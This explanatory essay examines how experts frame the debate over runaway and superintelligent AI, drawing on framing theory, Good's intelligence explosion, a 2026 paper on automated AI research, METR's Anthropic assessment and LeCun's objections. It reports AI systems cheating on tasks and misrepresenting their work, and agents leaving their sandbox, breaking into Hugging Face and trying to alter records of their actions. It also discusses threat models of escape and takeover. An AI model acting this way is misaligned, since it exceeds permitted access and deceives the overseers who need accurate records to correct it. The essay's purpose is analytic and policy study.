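# How AI researchers and industry leaders frame the debate over dangerous, runaway and superintelligent AI

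## What the debate is about and what framing means

Researchers, company leaders, philosophers and officials disagree about whether artificial intelligence could escape human control, how bad that would be, and what people should do about it in advance. The worry is older than the AI industry. In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, said that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control" (reprinted in Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). Some executives now speak in similar terms. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in late 2026 that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

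Other experts think this misdescribes the technology or focuses on the wrong problem. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" and expect it to change society at the pace that people and institutions adapt, however powerful it becomes. Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's team on AI ethics, and other critics of the industry want attention on the present harms of deployed AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and poor working conditions. Since 2009, the parties have conducted much of the debate through closed conferences, open letters, surveys of experts and public warnings. Organizers choose who attends a conference, drafters choose how a letter is worded, and the terms used in the debate are ambiguous.

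### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across roughly the full range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all humans on essentially all of them. Definitions differ widely in how much capability they require. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, puts AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years to work on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to do the work perhaps ten times faster. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), an explainer for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, requires only that a system "far surpasses our cognitive abilities". A machine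 clearly better than the best expert in every field could meet Hastings-Woodhouse's definition but not DeepMind's. The explainer also quotes Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, on "AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", phrases which imply that people also use the terms in other ways.

The United States government uses the word "superintelligence" much more broadly. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). Hindustan Times reported in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026) that he signed it hours after a lunch on AI risks with nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders. The order keeps the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based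 system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people, including a spam filter. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Under the federal usage, such a ban would cover a good deal of ordinary software as well as the hypothetical machine that the industry means by the word.

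An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, compressing years of progress into months or less. Usage of this term varies too. Hastings-Woodhouse first treats "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "fast takeoff" as names for machines surpassing human intelligence, but later adds that an explosion also implies a sudden trigger followed by very rapid growth. A 2023 survey of machine learning researchers that she cites quantified it as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster over less than five years.

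Genewein and colleagues point out that "singularity" has a strict mathematical meaning that most people ignore. A quantity that grows exponentially has a constant relative growth rate, $dx/dt = kx$, and stays finite at all times. In hyperbolic growth, the relative rate rises with the quantity. The simplest case is $dx/dt = kx^2$, which gives $x(t) = x_0/(1 - kx_0t)$ and reaches infinity at the finite time $t = 1/(kx_0)$, called the singularity. People now use the word for any very fast takeoff, including ones with no such point in the mathematics. In finite systems, friction usually slows growth long before a singularity.

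Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. Turing imagined machines taking control, while Wang warned leaders against a "handover" of society to AI, in which people give control away. Both lead to loss of control, but security measures can prevent only the first. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. Speakers often conflate it with loss of control, but either can happen without the other. People might lose control of a system for a week and recover, or they might die out because somebody used a perfectly obedient system to design a weapon.

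### Framing and agenda-setting

Framing is a concept from the study of political communication. Robert Entman, then at Northwestern University, wrote in *Framing* (1993) that people frame a subject when they pick out certain parts of it and make those parts "more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. He distinguished four functions of a frame: to define a problem, name its cause, judge it morally and propose a remedy. A text may perform only some of them. His example was the cold-war frame in American foreign news, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge and American support for the other side as the remedy.

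Entman illustrated the power of framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. One response would save 200 for certain. The other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. With that wording, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the experimenters described the same option as 400 certain deaths, 22 percent chose it.

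The two wordings describe identical outcomes, so the experiment isolates the effect of wording. Frames in the AI debate are rarely equivalent in this way. A speaker who blames careless companies and a speaker who blames rivalry between states are making different factual claims, and one of them may be right. Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anybody.

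Agenda-setting is influence over which questions get discussed, as distinct from which answers win. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw gave the idea its name in 1972. During the 1968 presidential campaign they had asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and the voters' ranking closely matched the amount of news coverage that each issue got. (A match of that kind can't settle whether the news led the voters or followed them.)

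In practice, framing and agenda-setting overlap. Entman noted that before the 1991 Gulf War, American politicians argued over whether to attack Iraq soon or give sanctions more time, and tacitly agreed to leave out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Proposing negotiation was not considered respectable, so the press gave it little coverage, and few people took it up as a result. A conference organiser who gives a day to controlling superintelligence and no time to working conditions similarly limits what gets debated, whatever the speakers conclude.

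A single term can also carry a frame. Entman, drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, observed that once most people accept a term such as "affirmative action", anyone who uses another risks losing credibility. The Trump administration has tried to achieve this effect by decree, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Trump called people who still use the old term "the enemy". In November 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, corrected a reporter who had asked whether an AI error caused a nationwide halt to flights, though Hendrix (2026) writes in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* that Mullin almost seemed to be joking. Of Entman's four functions, the new name serves almost only moral judgement. The White House chose it to convey "promise" and "potential", and it identifies no problem that would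 need a remedy. Uptake is patchy so far. Giella found that half of the 12 Office of Science projects in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" had "AI" in their names.

### A worked example: Good's ultraintelligent machine

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the Second World War. In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

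*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Readers who know only the passage above may mistake it for a warning. In Entman's terms, the problem is that human survival is in doubt. Good left the cause mostly unstated. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat's reading, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, is that people faced troubles too complex for human thinking, such as the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. The moral judgement is that building the machine is good and urgent, and the remedy is to build it early and make it docile.

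Barrat observes that people who quote Good almost always drop both the opening line and the proviso about docility. Each cut changes the frame. Good no longer appears to be proposing a rescue when the opening line is missing, and dropping the proviso removes the problem of control, leaving a prediction of triumph.

Good framed the same problem, that people may be unable to control an ultraintelligent machine, in two different ways. In 1965 he located the cause in the machine, which might not be docile enough, and this implies that the remedy is better design. In 1998, at the age of 82, he wrote a biographical note for an award ceremony. Nobody read it aloud there, but Barrat got a copy from Good's former assistant. In it, Good suspected that "survival" in the opening line of his 1965 paper should read "extinction". He thought that international competition made it impossible for people to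 prevent the machines from taking over. He compared humanity to lemmings and offered no remedy. The intelligence explosion works the same way in both accounts, but the second locates the cause in the rivalry between states. A well-designed machine is then no longer enough, since a rival may build a worse one first.

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts the same mechanism and emphasizes a third cause, the decisions of companies. She writes that an explosion becomes far more probable if they choose to automate AI research. A legislature could adopt her remedies, such as a pause in developing the most powerful systems, or compulsory safety standards and testing.

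The cause people blame narrows the choice of remedy but does not determine it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) blamed competition five years before Good did and concluded that laws against such machines would merely ensure that somebody else got them first. A diplomat who also blamed competition could propose a treaty if they believed rivals could keep an agreement. Vinge suggested putting more effort into combining human and computer abilities, which he thought was an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI alone and one that people might be able to guide.

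Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was the main link between Good and the present debate. At a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, he renamed the event "the Singularity" and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He complained that Good had not followed the idea to its disturbing conclusion, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, developed the argument at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014), where the possible outcomes range from extremely good to human extinction. In a review essay, the AI researcher Goertzel (2015) summed up Bostrom's remedy as heavy regulation, perhaps with advanced work restricted to a small set of government-approved researchers. Much of the book, however, concerns the technical problem of controlling such a machine, which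 Good's proviso had already raised.

### Who speaks and who convenes

The speakers have different professions. Good and Narayanan are academic researchers, and Bostrom is a philosopher. Genewein and colleagues are company scientists, though one of them, Shane Legg, also co-founded DeepMind. Altman and Wang are executives with products to sell, and Hastings-Woodhouse advises readers to discount such people's predictions because companies gain from hype. Her own explainer also promotes a cause, and ends by directing readers to a plan for preventing uncontrolled AGI from being built.

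Economists joined the argument before most executives did. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), over how abruptly AI might take off. MIRI published the book and, in its opening pages, introduced Hanson by his university posts but Yudkowsky as "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement". This is a small example of how a publisher can frame a debate by the way it introduces the participants.

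Three organisations have convened much of the debate since 2009. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), founded in 1979, is the field's scientific society and holds a large annual conference. It had no stake in any one account of the danger when its president called a closed meeting on the subject in 2009. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, works to steer powerful technologies away from what it calls extreme large-scale risks. It organises conferences and open letters and lobbies for particular laws. It has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe and describes itself as the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, although the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) dates from 2000. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit led by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, does technical research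 and advocacy. It is best known for a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, published in May 2023 with the signatures of several hundred scientists and executives.

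## The argument that AI could run out of control

Twenty-two researchers argued in detail on 28 September 2026 that AI could run out of control, possibly within a few years. Their paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), considers what would follow if AI systems took over the research and development (R&D) that produces new AI systems. Three of the researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Others work for AI companies. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, and Dawn Song is a professor at Berkeley and a vice president at Meta. Eric Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, convened the 2009 AAAI meeting, whose participants were mostly sceptical of an intelligence explosion. The researchers wrote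 in a personal capacity for a University of Cambridge programme on AI science and policy, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*.

Their argument begins with AI systems taking over a growing share of AI research. A company can run many copies of one system, so its research workforce grows far beyond the people it employs. That workforce builds better systems, which do the research faster and better. People oversee less and less of the process, and eventually they may be unable to direct or stop it. Companies have documented the automation of research, and there is now some evidence that it has sped up progress at one of them. The enormous workforce, the self-sustaining loop and a permanent loss of control are extrapolations.

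Chan and colleagues need much less than Good's ultraintelligent machine, only a system that is good at AI research. They expect companies to automate that work before most other work, because it is digital, success is often easy to measure, and whoever automates it gains a large competitive advantage. They also concentrate on software. A company can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, two of the 22 authors, had made the software-only argument a year earlier in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

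### How much of the research AI already does

According to Anthropic, AI systems did 1% of its R&D work in March 2026 with people supervising them only at a high level, and 26% by August. The share of its approved code that AI wrote rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the building of a frontier model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. The code figure is mostly evidence about engineering. The 26% figure covers R&D work more broadly, so it bears more directly on the argument that AI could run out of control.

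The systems still have obvious weaknesses. Chan and colleagues note that the systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that in September GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. Observers also disagree about what all this use of AI amounts to. Some see the beginning of Good's feedback loop, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Others see better tools for human researchers, comparable to the move from paper to spreadsheets.

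Full automation is a forecast. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs for them. That length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the recent trend holds, by mid-2028 AI systems will be completing projects that take a human expert several months. Chan and colleagues call such extrapolations tentative.

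### A workforce of copies

Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could run enough AI to equal millions. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about $10^{13}$ tokens (fragments of words) per day. On a test of AI research skills, models produced about $5 \times 10^5$ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

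The result assumes that a system as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's systems do, and that all of the computing power would go to research, leaving none for customers. And 20 million researchers wouldn't make progress thousands of times faster than a few thousand do, since many would duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. How much the extra labour helps depends on the returns to research effort, $r$.

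### Why the loop accelerates when r is above 1

Let $A$ stand for the quality of AI software and $E$ for the effective amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much faster progress gets when labour increases. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas are to find as software improves. While people do the research, $E$ grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, better software means more or better researchers, so the authors assume that $E$ is proportional to $A$. Substituting $E = kA$ and dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate:

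$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^{\lambda-\beta}, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, then $r$ is above 1 and the growth rate rises as $A$ rises, because each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one uses up. If $r$ is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows. If $r$ is exactly 1, the two effects cancel.

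The paper takes its values from estimates that Ho and Whitfill made using historical data from three subfields of AI research. The central estimates of $r$ run from 1.2 to 1.9, and averaging the exponents gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so $r$ is about 1.39. The paper assumes that software quality now doubles every 4.5 months. The table shows what happens to later doublings with those values and, for comparison, with two smaller values of $\lambda$.

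| $r$ | $\lambda - \beta$ | Length of the first five doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0.39 | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 |
| 0.70 | −0.30 | 4.5, 5.5, 6.8, 8.4, 10.3 |

With $r$ at 1.39, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings ($\log_2(10)/0.39$). The paper rounds this up to nine, which take about 17 months in total. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of current progress takes 5.2 weeks, hence the figure of "about five weeks". With $r$ at 0.70, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

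The 17-month figure depends on $r$ staying constant throughout. Software quality rises about 370-fold over the 8.5 doublings, so an estimate from past research has to hold far outside the conditions that produced it. If the doublings kept getting shorter without end, the equation would reach infinite progress after only about 19 months, a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Chan and colleagues say this cannot happen, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware has a maximum speed. They also accept that $r$ must eventually fall below 1, and nobody knows how much progress is possible before it does. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, deliberately includes cases in which the loop only multiplies the speed of progress by some amount, or soon fizzles out.

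### Objections to the loop

The obvious objection is that research has diminishing returns. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. The parameter $r$ already accounts for this, but no one has measured it very well. The 90% credible intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values at which the loop fades. Ho and Whitfill had to approximate research labour by counting the people who had published papers, which can make the estimate too high or too low.

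Computing power grew rapidly during the period the estimates cover, so some apparent improvements in software may have come from the extra hardware or may work only at a large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, for example, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. If companies had to improve software with a fixed stock of chips, $r$ would be lower than the historical data suggest. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and counting those would raise $r$.

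Limited computing power threatens the loop in another way, because researchers need it to test ideas. A company with 20 million automated researchers and the same number of chips could run out of computing power for experiments long before it ran out of ideas. Whitfill and Wu, whose analysis Chan and colleagues cite, found that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help by themselves, since they would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. Whether experiments do have to grow like that is unknown, and I think it is the central question in the dispute. Researchers can already predict some results at large scale from very small models, and automated researchers might get better at it.

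Data could also run short. On present trends, the supply of internet text will be growing too slowly by 2028 to support even the current pace. In mathematics and coding, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can quickly check whether an attempt worked. Much of AI research can be checked this way too, but less of biology can, because feedback there often requires waiting for laboratory results.

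Some tasks may also resist automation, and these would limit the overall speedup. If AI finished 26% of a project instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, the project would go only about 1.35 times faster. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth, provided that automation advances fast enough. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. This result comes from a model, and two of the paper's four authors also co-wrote the September paper. There are no good data on which research tasks will stay difficult to automate, and no direct evidence on how much long training runs, which can take three months or more, would slow the loop.

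### METR's finding at Anthropic

Until November 2026, outsiders had to rely almost entirely on company statements. Anthropic supplied both the 1% to 26% figure and the 80% figure, and Clark co-wrote the company document that contains the latter. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and Anthropic's framing of the survey.

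METR then got much closer access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks on the work, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Its main conclusion was that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

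The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

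Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier 90% acceleration to April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

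Readers can't check that guess. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that the redactions include the reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that they also include the analysis of bottlenecks. METR reported that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The objections depend on whether such a bottleneck exists, and the public can't check METR's finding.

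Anthropic described AI's effect on its research more modestly in public than in private. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress.

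Doubling overall progress requires researchers to work far more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasons that progress comes from computing power as well as research ideas, so if only the ideas speed up, they have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding ideas takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings her rough estimate to tenfold. In April, Anthropic had put the requirement at roughly ten times the uplift it then observed, which would be about 40-fold, while Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about fivefold. Because these estimates differ so much, reports of how productive staff feel are weak evidence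 of how fast AI is improving.

Forecasters still reacted strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI good enough to replace all its human researchers, unless somebody deliberately slows things down. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's finding is strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that it will be followed by an explosion, which he calls "far from inevitable". A doubling of speed rules out the view that computing power was already a severe bottleneck, but it could still become one later, which he always thought more plausible.

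### Losing oversight and control

Even if the loop accelerates, people lose control only if they also fail to oversee it. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, a position paper, treats the volume of work as a central difficulty and tries to estimate how much research output people would have to supervise. On the earlier figures, if 5,000 employees oversaw 20 million automated researchers, each would have to review 4,000 days of work every day. They could use other AI systems to do the reviewing, but Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem. People who no longer do the research may also lose the skills they need to spot mistakes in it.

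Chan and colleagues write that systems with harmful aims could exploit weak oversight by corrupting the training of their successors or by escaping the environment meant to contain them. Something like such an escape has already happened on a small scale. OpenAI had assigned roughly 1,200 agents to separate cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This is good evidence that containment can fail. Chan and colleagues go further and suggest that more capable systems might survive outside their operators' computers in networks that people could not shut down, with human extinction as the extreme outcome, though nobody has observed anything of that kind.

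Loss of control is one of three classes of risk in the paper. Another is that capabilities outrun society's ability to adapt, including to cyberattacks, biological attacks and disruption of the labour market. In the paper's example, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. The third is the erosion of checks on power, which could happen even if AI did as it was told. A state with a modest lead in AI could turn it into a decisive military advantage, and rivals who feared this might strike first. A small group with secret access to the best systems could threaten the institutions meant to restrain it.

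In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 of 25 AI researchers named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. They disagreed about whether it would lead to an intelligence explosion.

### What the authors ask for and how they frame it

Chan and colleagues give policymakers three priorities. The most immediate is to find out what is happening inside the companies by requiring them to report how much research AI does and how fast it is progressing, and perhaps by using on-site auditors. Governments should also develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from GovAI, the research institute where Chan works, lists a "speed limit on capabilities growth", the option to shut down dangerous experiments, and international agreements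 to pace progress, which some company staff have also called for. Finally, governments should prepare society for the consequences, with emergency plans and safeguards on their own use of AI. Reporting and audits would be useful even if the loop is weak, because they would supply the missing data on bottlenecks and on $r$.

In terms of Entman's four functions, the problem is that AI may advance faster than people can oversee it or adapt to it. The cause is the automation of AI research, and competition between companies and between states makes it harder to slow down. The moral judgement is mild. The authors write that "we are not sufficiently prepared" without blaming anyone in particular, and they give real weight to the medical and scientific benefits. The remedy is government action prepared in advance.

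Chan and colleagues put less weight than Hastings-Woodhouse on companies' decisions. They write that companies aim to automate AI research, but all three of their priorities are for policymakers, and none involves asking the companies to stop. Mowshowitz lists that among the possibilities: "The labs could choose to stop." At least five of the 22 authors on the Chan paper have ties to AI companies, which might explain the omission. Still, the reporting rules and resident auditors they propose would burden those same companies. They also warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one.

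The authors phrase their central claim as a question in the title and use "could" in the text. Olson (2026) words the claim more strongly in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, a report published the same day, writing that AI models able to automate their own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion. Olson adds further down that the authors consider one far from certain.

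## Other accounts of the danger: tools, present harms, normal technology and the race between states

People who accept the same facts about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026 disagree about what went wrong. Researchers who fear loss of control see a small, early case of AI systems escaping their operators. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says the agents did what OpenAI had asked. He blames the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain the agents, which he calls "leaky and horribly designed". *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports these remarks and adds that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, held OpenAI's management responsible. LeCun's diagnosis calls for better engineering and Bessent's for holding managers to account, but neither by itself gives a reason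 to slow AI down.

### AI as a controllable tool

LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist and founded AMI Labs, which is building an alternative to large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. He therefore stands to gain commercially if LLMs prove limited, just as the companies that make them stand to gain if they succeed. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with a Google executive, he nevertheless says he has no doubt that machines will eventually match human intelligence in every domain. A year earlier, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he thought this could happen within five to ten years, though probably with designs other than LLMs.

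His technical argument starts from how LLMs work. An LLM produces text one token at a time by giving every possible next token a probability, which is feasible because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to give a useful probability to every possible next frame of a video, so LeCun thinks the same method teaches a system little about the physical world. He wants systems to learn a world model instead. A world model takes the current state of the world, $s_t$, and an imagined action, $a_t$, and predicts the next state:

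$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

A system with a good $f$ can plan. Before acting, it searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted outcome has the lowest cost, where the cost $C$ measures how far the outcome is from the goal:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} C(s_T)$$

A pure LLM does no such search. LeCun's design, JEPA, learns an abstract description of the world that leaves out unpredictable details, and it makes predictions within that description. He compares this to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its temperature without tracking individual molecules.

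LeCun would make the system safe by adding guardrails to its search, so that it rejects any plan it expects to break them. Digital Watch summarises this as making AI "safe by construction", with a risk similar to that of air travel. He expects people to direct such systems for a long time, as a professor directs research assistants who may be cleverer than the professor. He is less consistent about the safety of today's models. In May 2026 he argued on the Unsupervised Learning podcast (*Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, 2026) that LLMs are intrinsically unsafe and can't predict the consequences of their actions. Five months later in Seoul he said that developers could fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers.

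At the same event he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction. Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, reports his argument that current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity and that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system can appear suddenly. He wants suitable safety standards but opposes slowing development or restricting open models, which anyone can download. In French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* he compares people who would block open models to the religious authorities who resisted the printing press.

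Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, says in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term" and that the Hugging Face break-in came from bad engineering. He points out that chemical engineers don't allow explosions just to see how bad they can get. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026), he calls self-improving AI a trope that futurists have been promoting since Good's paper.

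### Which predictions about capability failed

In early 2025 LeCun told the Big Technology Podcast that LLMs "really are incapable of inventing new things" and could only retrieve old solutions from their enormous memories. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge got Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, an extension of an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof includes 17.4 million lines of code for a computer to check, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). By then LeCun had already retreated somewhat, saying in Seoul that AI replays what people already know, except in mathematics and software.

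He also said in 2025 that LLMs spend a fixed amount of computation on every response and can't think for long about hard problems. Models now work on a single research task for hours. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, made a related argument in *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that these networks generalise within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it. The Riemann proof counts against a strong reading of that claim, though nobody has a good way to measure how different a new proof is from those in a model's training data.

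LeCun can partly defend his forecast. He had said that reasoning requires search, and that developers were adding a crude form of it to LLMs by generating many answers and picking out the good ones. He doesn't consider the result a pure LLM. The method suits mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers, which explains why he made exceptions for those fields. But this doesn't make his forecast correct, since the companies got to new mathematics by building on LLMs.

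Some of his other predictions are still open. He said there was "absolutely no way" that merely scaling up LLMs would produce human-level AI within two years, a period that ends in early 2027. He also maintains that LLMs don't reliably understand physical laws (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). After the Riemann proof, he joked that an AI that still can't drive is a funny kind of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*). Specialised systems do drive cars, so the joke applies only to general-purpose models.

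LeCun's exception for software is a problem for his view of runaway AI, because the feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe relies on software research. If LLMs can do original work in that field, the loop could start before anyone builds a system that understands the physical world. LeCun could still answer that research depends on asking good questions, which he thinks LLMs do badly.

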